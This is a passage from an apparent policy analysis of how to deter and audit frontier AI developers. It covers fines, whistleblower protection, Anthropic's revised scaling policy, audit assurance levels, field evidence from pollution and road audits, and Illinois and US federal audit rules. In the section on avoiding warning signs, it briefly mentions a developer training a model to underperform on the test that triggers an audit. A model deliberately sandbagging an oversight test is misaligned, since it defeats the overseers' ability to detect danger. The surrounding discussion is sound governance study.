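The company pays any fines and damages, and the people who decided on the release may have left by then. Deferring part of executives' pay addresses this, because they lose that part if the decision turns out badly. British banks, for example, must hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for several years and can reduce the deferred amount in the meantime. For this to work, the board or a regulator has to trace the harm to a decision before the company pays out the money.

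There seems to be no public example of a frontier developer deferring pay in this way. In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6 billion of their shares. Staff who sell shares have less to lose if a model they released turns out to be dangerous.

Whistleblower protection can raise the chance of detection, the other half of Becker's condition. For it to work, an employee has to notice the violation and report it, and an official has to act on the report. If ten of Tidewater's engineers knew about Marlin's flaw and each had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 40 percent. That is twice the detection rate needed to deter Tidewater under the EU fine, provided the report led to a penalty. Engineers on the same team influence each other, so the real chance would probably be lower.

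Under SB 53, a developer may not punish covered employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If one of them sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. A programmer on another team who came across a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

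California also offers no reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. But even 30 percent of a $1 million fine would be only $300,000, which is little for an engineer who may never work in the industry again. In Europe, the AI Office opened a channel for confidential reports in November 2025. Anthropic expanded its own reporting channels in early 2026 and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026).

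A developer can also lose a privilege, such as access to a country's market or eligibility for government contracts. This penalty works only if whoever grants the privilege can see the problem. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. xAI tightened its restrictions within days, and both countries later restored access. The pressure worked quickly because the images were public and anyone could check whether the problem had stopped. Governments could not respond this way to a model's hidden ability to help design a pathogen. Under some proposals, developers that pass an independent check would instead gain a safe harbour from certain lawsuits, and they could later lose that protection.

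### Harm larger than the company

The most serious objection to relying on liability is that a company can't lose more than it has. Steven Shavell (1986) called this the judgment-proof problem in a paper of that name. Someone whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. They also have too little reason to buy insurance, because much of it would cover losses they could never have paid.

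Suppose Tidewater has $20 billion in assets and releasing Marlin early creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so Tidewater ought to forgo its $300 million and repair the flaw. But it can pay at most $20 billion, so its expected liability is only $20 million. It would release Marlin early, and increasing the damages would not change that decision.

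A fine for missing the benchmark works better here because the overseer can impose it without waiting for the catastrophe. With a 20 percent chance of a $1.5 billion fine, Tidewater's expected penalty is $300 million, fifteen times its expected liability for the catastrophe, and it can afford the fine. This is one of the best arguments for benchmarks, although it assumes that someone has written a benchmark for the relevant danger.

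Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed another solution in 2024. When a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. If Marlin's flaw is 50 times as likely to cause a small accident as the catastrophe, the chance of a small accident is 5 percent. Damages of $20 billion would then make Tidewater's expected payment $1 billion, equal to the expected harm. But the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so an accident that did $10 million of harm would usually justify less than $100 million. The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before the catastrophe.

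### Developers that believe they are safe

Penalties deter people who know they might be doing wrong, but a developer that sincerely thinks its model is safe will not expect to pay one. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Marlin exceeds the limit and a 50 percent chance that auditors would catch it if it did. With a $1.5 billion fine, the expected penalty is $375 million, more than the $300 million gain. But if Tidewater's managers believe the chance that Marlin exceeds the limit is only 2 percent, they will expect a penalty of $15 million and release the model. To deter them, the fine would have to exceed $30 billion.

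Economists have long known that misjudgement weakens deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, list imperfect knowledge of the probability and size of sanctions among the complications of the basic theory, and economic models of AI deployment include optimistic developers. Competition makes the problem worse, because if five developers have similar models and disagree about the danger, the first to release will tend to be the most optimistic, who is also the most likely to be underestimating the risk.

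The law partly excuses such optimism. California does not penalise a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The EU fine applies only if the developer was at least negligent. Both rules are fair to companies that make honest mistakes, but those mistakes can still be serious. A case-by-case reviewer can refuse a release without showing that anyone was at fault.

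The best reply is to penalise developers for failing to investigate. Even if Tidewater's managers are wrong about whether Marlin is safe, they almost certainly know whether they tested it in long conversations. If the overseer requires that test and fines developers for skipping it, an optimistic developer has to produce evidence that might change its mind. This works only for tests that somebody thought to require. An insurer could help with the rest, because it doesn't share the founders' enthusiasm and can refuse cover until it sees better evidence.

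### Effort shifts to what the overseer measures

If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend more time on the test and less on curiosity or clear thinking, which are harder to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) shows that when several tasks compete for someone's time, a stronger reward for one takes effort away from the others. If an important task can't be measured, it may be best to reward the measurable ones only weakly.

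Anthropic's safety policy is a real example. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. The company activated the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the security work focused on a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's network, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. He thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic may have neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

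Karnofsky also credits the old policy with a success. Making a model resist attempts to get help with biological or chemical weapons required work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would have achieved less without a written requirement. So a target can get a company to do difficult things, but the company will probably do less of what the target leaves out. He was defending a change he had led, which gave him a reason to dwell on the old policy's faults, but his account fits the theory well.

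*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Large fines could have the same effect on any developer that grades its own tests. A regulator who increases the penalty for missing a benchmark should therefore also have someone other than the developer do more of the testing.

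### Competition and Anthropic's pause pledge

A fine that deters a developer with a comfortable lead can fail to deter one in a close race, because competition increases what a developer gains by releasing early. If Tidewater would lose $300 million by waiting, a 20 percent chance of a $1.5 billion fine is enough to offset the gain from releasing early. If waiting would let a rival take customers worth $2 billion, the same fine would not be enough even if detection were certain.

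Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an early version as requiring it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Version 3.0 removed the pledge on February 24, 2026. The company kept its existing safeguards, but the stronger ones it had expected to need for future models became recommendations for the whole industry. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on risk.

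Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet some of the later requirements, such as protecting weights from the most capable governments.

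Anthropic's new policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), puts more weight on competition. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, and gave up the pledge because it expected safety and competition to conflict.

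There is a reasonable case for the decision. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the required protection by then without pausing or nearly pausing, possibly for years. Williams and Freund, who disliked the change at first, came to think it was better to admit this than to keep a promise the company would not honour. They also point out that the promise was weaker than it looked, because since its second version the policy had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

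Some commenters on Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, an online forum, were less forgiving. One argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Others said that people had relied on the pledge, even in choosing their careers. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause if it thinks it should, but this gives outsiders nothing to enforce.

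The episode is good evidence that a voluntary promise does not survive strong competition. It is weaker evidence about fines, because Anthropic faced no legal penalty for breaking or changing its pledge. If Tidewater's rivals had to obey the same limit, its gain from early release might fall from $2 billion back towards $300 million. An ordinary fine would then be effective again, at least among developers within the regulator's reach. Anthropic's policy suggests that an arrangement closer to pre-approval is probably best, with third parties deciding which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

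### Reputation and insurers' scrutiny

Defenders of small fines reply that the fine isn't the main penalty. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns developers that they could also lose the public's goodwill if they violate the law. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) describes a $1 million maximum as high enough to encourage compliance, but the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes at similar figures "modest".

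If California had a 20 percent chance of catching Tidewater, the publicity would have to cost the company about $1.5 billion in lost business to meet Becker's condition. That is 1,500 times the fine. A loss that large is possible for a company that sells to banks and governments, because a bank that learns Tidewater lied about its tests may doubt its other claims.

But customers mostly punish a company for harming them. A business that uses Marlin to write software may stay even if a stranger uses it to attack a hospital, particularly if Marlin is the best model available. Customers also can't react to a violation until someone finds and publishes it, so reputational damage adds to the penalty but doesn't make detection more likely. If a developer uses a model only internally, customers may never hear of the problem.

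Insurers could improve detection, since they can ask for test results and inspect a company before agreeing to cover it. But an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit. If the limit is $300 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $300 million accident as in a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it will concentrate on preventing the accidents most likely to cost it money.

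## Targeted audits: choosing what to examine and who examines it

Audits are an overseer's main way of raising the chance of detection, and they can also find mistakes a developer made in good faith. But an audit's value depends on what the auditor examines, and an auditor who sees too little or relies on the client for next year's fee may miss even an obvious problem.

### Random, risk-based and for-cause audits

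An overseer can choose what to audit by lottery, by looking for warning signs, or in response to a specific suspicion. Suppose frontier developers together make 100 deployment decisions in a year, five of which are wrong releases, and the overseer can audit ten. A lottery would give each wrong release a 10 percent chance of being audited. That is half the chance of detection needed to deter Tidewater under the EU's maximum fine, even if the auditors found every flaw and the overseer won every case.

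A risk-based audit is more likely to find wrong releases because it concentrates on decisions with a warning sign. Suppose 20 of the 100 decisions involve a sudden jump in a model's hacking ability, and four of the five wrong releases are among them. If the overseer audits ten of those 20, it can expect to examine two wrong releases, compared with an average of 0.5 if it chose ten of the 100 at random. However, the fifth wrong release has no chance of being examined, and developers that know the warning sign will try not to show it.

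The overseer could instead use eight audits on decisions with the warning sign and two on a random sample of the rest. It would then expect to examine about 1.6 wrong releases. The two random audits would seldom find one, but over several years they would show how often wrong releases occur without the warning sign. The US Internal Revenue Service uses random audits in this way. It scores tax returns with a secret formula to decide which ones to examine, and it audits a random sample to keep the formula accurate.

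A for-cause audit begins with a reason to suspect a particular decision, such as an accident or a whistleblower's report. This kind of audit is the most likely to find a problem, but often the harm has already happened, as with the outside inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face.

Frontier AI has only about half a dozen leading developers, so an overseer could audit all of them every year. It would still have to choose which models, decisions and records to examine at each one, because a large developer produces far more of these than anyone could check.

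### A model, a decision or a whole company

An audit of a model examines what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. An auditor might find, for example, that Marlin gives out attack code in long conversations. An audit of a decision checks what the managers knew when they released Marlin and whether they followed their own rules. The auditor might find that they skipped the test on long conversations because a rival was about to launch. An audit of the organisation covers everything the company does that could cause serious harm, including its security, its internal use of models and the pressures on its staff.

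In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should concentrate on the organisation, because an accurate finding about one part of a company can give a false impression of the whole. They call this an abstraction error. For example, the public version of Marlin might be well controlled while Tidewater's engineers use an internal version that refuses nothing and can edit the company's code. Or Tidewater might protect its customer service well but store Marlin's weights on a server that a thief could easily break into.

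An audit can also go out of date, because Tidewater could relax a filter or send some requests to a different model without changing the weights the auditor tested. A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model that refuses to plan an attack in one conversation might still help with it if a program split the job into innocent-looking steps.

An organisational audit avoids many of these errors but is much harder. It also tends to produce conclusions such as "the company's controls are adequate", which another auditor can't easily check. A finding that Marlin failed 60 times in 10,000 long conversations is narrower, but anyone with the same access can try to reproduce it. An overseer probably needs both, using tests of individual models to check whether the company's procedures work in practice.

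### What an auditor must be able to see

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest level, an auditor mostly has to trust what the company says. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception, even by a company determined to cheat.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the audit can establish | What it can miss | Rough cost |
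|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, usually for a few weeks; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews, over months | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; whether the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
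| AAL-3, high | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety decisions, over several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; sabotaged monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

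The costs are rough guesses, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Several contributors also work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. But the levels are useful because they make it harder for a company to present three weeks of testing as proof that there are no serious problems.

AAL-1 was the highest level auditors had reached by January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They think AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if developers and auditors agree on methods and on how to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with large investments, and they call both dates uncertain.

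The chance of finding Marlin's flaw depends on the audit's level. An AAL-1 auditor, like a reviewer under pre-approval, would find it only by thinking to test long conversations. An AAL-2 auditor could also read Tidewater's test plan, notice that every test used a single message and ask why. If Tidewater had tested long conversations and deleted the bad result, an AAL-2 auditor might never know unless an employee mentioned it in an interview. An AAL-3 auditor would have complete logs and would probably notice the missing test.

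AAL-2 auditors examine samples, so they are much more likely to catch widespread carelessness than a single well-hidden lie. Suppose Tidewater has records of 200 safety tests and an auditor checks 20 of them at random. If staff ran 20 tests badly, the auditor has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If managers falsified only two, the chance of finding at least one of those is about 19 percent. An auditor can improve these odds by choosing the tests that mattered most to the release, but a manager deciding which tests to falsify can also work out which ones those are.

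Even a skilled auditor can see only what the company allows, unless the law requires more access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. Similarly, financial auditors can qualify their opinion or decline to give one if a client withholds important evidence. These responses give the company a reason to cooperate if customers, insurers or regulators act on the auditor's opinion.

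### Evidence from factories, roads and workplaces

Nobody has run a controlled trial of audits on AI developers. The best evidence comes from four field studies in other industries, where researchers could compare hundreds of sites.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, that tested a different system. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, the experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 of which entered the new system. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid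 the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

Under the traditional system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, which suggests that the main problem was incentives rather than a few dishonest firms. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

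The same researchers then studied the state's own inspectors in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a random group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Inspectors cited these factories for violations more than twice as often as the others, but the factories complied only slightly better. An earlier version of the study found that the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those with emissions at least five times the limit.

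The extra visits seem to have achieved little because officials already knew roughly where to look. When officials chose which factories to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The estimate comes from simulations with an economic model, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct results. The officials' advantage is still impressive, because the study also found that they had poor information about how much each factory polluted.

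Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) examined road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. A village normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for officials to tell a random group of villages, before construction began, that they would certainly be audited. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials should have cost. About 28 percent of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with about 19 percent in villages told to expect one. Project leaders who expected an audit also gave more jobs to their relatives, which was harder for auditors to object to.

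Random safety inspections can reduce workplace injuries, but informed choices about where to inspect seem to prevent more. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but didn't. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries afterwards and 26 percent lower injury costs, with no sign that they lost jobs or sales. In a later study of federal inspections, the same researchers estimated that better targeting could have prevented about twice as many serious injuries.

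### What carries over to a handful of developers

The finding about auditors' pay is the most likely to carry over to AI. In any industry, an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. In 2000, for example, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after a huge accounting fraud. The size of the effect in Gujarat probably doesn't carry over, because its auditors were little known and faced almost no risk of exposure, whereas the press around the world would report a scandal at an AI auditor.

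Olken's result is encouraging for AI, since an overseer with six developers to watch can guarantee that each one is audited. The villages also changed their behavior before any auditor arrived, which is what an overseer needs if it can't stop a release in advance. But even when villages knew an audit was coming, the missing money fell by only about a third, which would be a poor result for a safeguard against catastrophes. The extra jobs for relatives suggest that developers would also move their shortcuts to places auditors don't check.

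AI officials may not be able to choose as well as Gujarat's inspectors, who visited the same kinds of factories year after year and could often see or smell a problem. An AI official has a few years of experience with products that change every few months. Officials could still do better than a lottery by using obvious signs, such as a large gain in ability or an unusually short period of testing, but nobody has shown that they would do three times better.

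The workplace study provides little evidence about preventing catastrophes. An inspector knows that an unguarded saw is dangerous because saws injure people every year, and the researchers could count injuries to see whether inspections helped. A serious error in AI may have no precedent, so an auditor may not recognise its cause, and a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that the audits worked.

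There are also too few AI companies to repeat these experiments on them. Suppose an overseer audited three of six developers, chosen at random, and all three later had better safety records than the other three. Even if the audits had no effect, this result, the clearest possible, would occur by chance one time in 20. Overseers could learn more by randomising within companies. For instance, they could randomly assign some releases a full audit and others a brief one, then have a second team look for flaws the audits missed.

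### When the developer pays its auditor

The Gujarat reforms suggest how to make AI auditors more independent. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and the overseer could assign the auditors and pay them a fixed fee from that fund. A second team could repeat some of the work, and auditors whose results it confirmed could earn a bonus.

With only a few qualified auditors, choosing one at random would offer less protection than it did in Gujarat. If three firms could audit Tidewater, each would have a good chance of being chosen in a later year and might not want a reputation for being difficult. Having a second team repeat the audit may therefore matter more than choosing the auditor at random. Repetition is easiest for tests of a model, because the second team can ask the same questions. But two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a company takes safety seriously, so a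 bonus for agreeing with the second team might encourage an auditor to write what everyone expects.

Brundage and colleagues propose lighter rules at the lower levels. AAL-1 auditors would disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 auditors would also need other sources of income and would have to wait before moving between an auditing firm and a developer. The requirement that someone other than the company pay the auditor would start only at AAL-3. Given the evidence from Gujarat, it seems this requirement should start at a lower level. AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, but an auditor who fears losing an honest client can still be too lenient.

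They also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The board inspects accounting firms' work and can punish them. Its reports show why auditors need oversight. In 2023 it found that auditors had given an opinion without enough evidence in 46 percent of the audits it inspected. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately inspects riskier ones.

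### Avoiding the warning signs

If an overseer audits every model with a large jump in hacking ability, Tidewater could release the same improvement in four small steps. It could also call a new model an update, test it less thoroughly so that the score stays low, or train it to do badly on the test that triggers an audit. A rival could file a false complaint to keep Tidewater's engineers busy before a launch.

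An overseer can make evasion harder by using evidence that the developer does not control, such as outsiders' test results and the amount of computing power a cloud provider has sold to the developer. It can measure improvement since the last audit instead of since the last release, which would prevent developers from avoiding audits by releasing in small steps. It can also keep its exact formula for selecting audits secret, as tax authorities do, while keeping the safety rules public.

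Some disclosures should trigger an audit automatically, even though developers could conceal the information. For example, if Tidewater relaxes one of its own safety thresholds shortly before a release, an independent auditor should find out why. Automatic audits would discourage honest disclosure if they were all long and costly, so it would often be better to start with a brief check.

### Too few auditors

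There is a shortage of people who can test frontier models, examine a company's security and recognise when a test result is too good to be true. Money should be a smaller obstacle to good audits, since even $5 million a year would be 0.01 percent of Tidewater's $50 billion turnover.

Independence rules make the shortage worse. Many people with the right experience have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one or would like a job at one. If auditors had to wait two years after leaving a developer, they would be more independent, but their knowledge of its methods could be several generations out of date. A sensible compromise might let a former employee advise on technical questions but not sign the report or audit a former employer.

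Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists in security, biology and other fields, since few firms will have all the necessary skills. They also suggest accrediting auditors and automating routine tests. Automation would free experts to investigate surprises, but if every auditor used the same software, they might all miss the same flaw. An auditor who works with competing companies could also accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another. Working on the company's premises reduces this risk but makes it easier for the company to watch the auditor.

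If auditing grows rapidly, standards could fall before anyone notices. A developer that needs a certificate by a certain date will find someone to sign it, and a new firm that asks few questions can finish sooner than a careful one.

### Audits that arrive after the decision

An annual audit can come too late. If a flaw appears at a random point in the year, the next audit is six months away on average, and an AAL-2 audit then takes months. By then, Tidewater may have replaced Marlin with another model. The audit could still improve later decisions, but it would not have protected the people who used Marlin.

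Brundage and colleagues therefore propose different timetables for different parts of a company. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an additional review. Software would continuously monitor things that can change quickly, such as filters and the model's behavior. An audit's conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed. For instance, a finding about Marlin's filter would lapse once Tidewater replaced the filter.

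An auditor can do some of the work before the release without having a veto. In February, while Marlin is still in training, an auditor could read the test plan and point out that it includes no long conversations. Tidewater could ignore the advice, but its managers could no longer claim that they hadn't thought of the problem, which would make negligence easier for the overseer to prove. An AAL-3 auditor could also watch Tidewater make the release decision. But if Tidewater had to wait for the auditor's agreement, the arrangement would become pre-approval, with a private firm as the overseer.

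The drawback of auditing early is that the auditor sees an unfinished model. An early review would miss a mistake that engineers introduce in the last week of training, so the auditor would still have to confirm that the released model was the one it had examined. If the weights will be published, this check is worth doing before the release, even if it delays the download by a few days, because downloaded copies can't be retrieved afterwards.

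### What developers must do now

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From January 1, 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this gives the industry about a year and a half from the law's passage to develop the necessary expertise.

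The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy material or take it off the premises. The auditor must say in the report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

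This is mainly an audit of compliance. The developer still writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it and made the required disclosures. If Tidewater's framework did not cover long conversations, the auditor could find full compliance while Marlin gave out attack code. The statute does not explicitly require the auditor to test a model. Reading decision records and assessing controls would resemble parts of AAL-2, but without testing, the audit would lack much of what even AAL-1 provides.

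Its rules on independence are also weak. Neither party can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did under Gujarat's traditional system, and the law does not require anyone to repeat the auditor's work. Even state officials may receive a report that the developer has redacted, which could make it hard for them to judge the quality of the audit.

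Only the state's attorney general can enforce the requirement. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A developer that skipped its first audit might pay about as much as an AAL-2 audit would have cost. Most large companies will probably comply anyway, since refusing a public legal duty would look bad, but the fine gives them little reason to pay for a thorough audit when a superficial one would satisfy the law. If the federal government adopts an equivalent audit requirement, the state can let developers follow the federal rules instead.

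The European Union has a stronger power, though it does not require a yearly audit. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the developer's documents don't contain the information it needs, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses. Since the Commission chooses the evaluators, they don't depend on the developer for future work.

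At the federal level in the United States, companies have only made promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of protection. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

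The accord leaves the most important details to the companies. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the agreement neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies how to test a model. The published commitments also don't set a minimum level of access or require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. One company could therefore invite an AAL-2 audit lasting several months while another paid for a short review of its paperwork, and both could claim to have met their commitments.

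On December 3, the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to announce by then how they planned to introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, they committed to have minimum internal standards in place and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards those auditors will check. This could work well if the auditors help write demanding standards, but an auditor who helped write a standard may be reluctant to criticise it later.

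None of these dates is legally enforceable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. A company that missed a deadline would face bad publicity and perhaps displeasure from the White House. Lying about an audit would be riskier, because federal law prohibits deceptive business practices and California penalises developers for materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

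## What economic models say about approval, liability and withdrawal

Fines and lawsuits influence a release because the developer anticipates them. In 1984, Steven Shavell, the economist who described the judgment-proof problem, asked when this deterrent is enough. His article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply before one. Later economists also considered that people learn about a risk over time and disagree about it, both of which matter a great deal for AI.

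### Shavell's four conditions

In Shavell's model, the choice between liability and safety rules depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it could escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more than the regulator about how dangerous their activity is and what it would cost to make it safer. A company that expects to pay for the harm will use that knowledge to choose its precautions, whereas a regulator may demand the wrong ones. Liability also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies as well as careless ones.

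Safety rules have the advantage over liability if the company couldn't pay for all the harm it might do, or if it would probably escape a lawsuit. That can happen when victims discover the harm only years later, or when each loses too little to make suing worthwhile.

These conditions conflict for a frontier model. Tidewater knows far more than any official about how it trained Marlin, which favors liability. But it couldn't pay for the worst catastrophes, and many victims couldn't trace their harm to Marlin. Running costs matter less than usual, because a regulator would supervise only about half a dozen leading developers. Shavell thought society should often use liability and safety rules together, and frontier AI seems a good candidate for that.

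But his conditions don't settle the choice between pre-approval and benchmarks, because both are safety rules. A regulator can fine a developer for missing a benchmark, or refuse approval, even if nobody has been able to sue. A reason for a veto has to come from models in which evidence about the risk arrives gradually.

### Learning before and after release

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is either good or bad for society, though nobody knows which. The company and the regulator share an estimate of the chance that the product is good, and they revise that estimate as evidence comes in. Before the product goes on sale, evidence comes from tests that the company pays for. Afterwards, it comes from ordinary use, which costs nothing extra and may reveal the truth faster or slower than the tests did.

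The best policy for society has three cut-offs. Suppose that Marlin is worth $1 million a day to society if it is good and costs $4 million a day if it is bad. Society breaks even when the chance that Marlin is good is 80 percent. With invented but reasonable cut-offs, Tidewater would abandon Marlin if testing reduced the chance to 20 percent, release it if the chance rose to 90 percent, and keep testing in between. After release, it would withdraw Marlin if the chance fell to 70 percent. The withdrawal cut-off is below the break-even point because a model in use keeps producing evidence, which could show that the bad news was a false alarm, and withdrawing the model ends that evidence.

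A company that nobody regulates would ignore all three cut-offs. In the model it earns the same whether its product is good or bad, so it releases at once and never withdraws. Henry and colleagues compare three ways to change this:

- Liability charges the company for as long as a bad product stays on the market.
- Withdrawal regulation lets the company choose when to release, but forces it to withdraw once the evidence is bad enough.
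- Authorisation gives the regulator control of both release and withdrawal, though the company still decides how long to go on testing before it gives up.

If the company collects the whole benefit of a good product, liability for the full harm of a bad one is enough to make it choose the right cut-offs by itself, because it then gains and loses exactly what society does.

Liability works less well if the product also benefits people who don't pay for it. Marlin might find a flaw in free software used by millions of people, most of whom would pay Tidewater nothing. If Tidewater still had to pay for all the harm, it would give up on some models that society would want. The regulator could reduce the charge until Tidewater withdrew Marlin at the right moment. But Tidewater would still have less to gain or lose than society, so it would abandon testing too easily and, if the tests went well,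 release too early.

Suppose a regulator can order withdrawal, and this power makes Tidewater withdraw at the same point as liability would. Tidewater keeps more of its earnings than under liability, so it has more reason to test. It also has a reason to delay the release until the evidence is stronger, because a model released on weak evidence is more likely to face an early withdrawal order. Henry and colleagues show that if testing is cheap enough, the company releases later under withdrawal regulation than under liability. This result is encouraging for a benchmark arrangement because it means a withdrawal power can improve decisions before release as well as correct them afterwards. The effect on decisions before release depends on the company expecting the regulator to act promptly on bad news.

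### Why approval should be lenient

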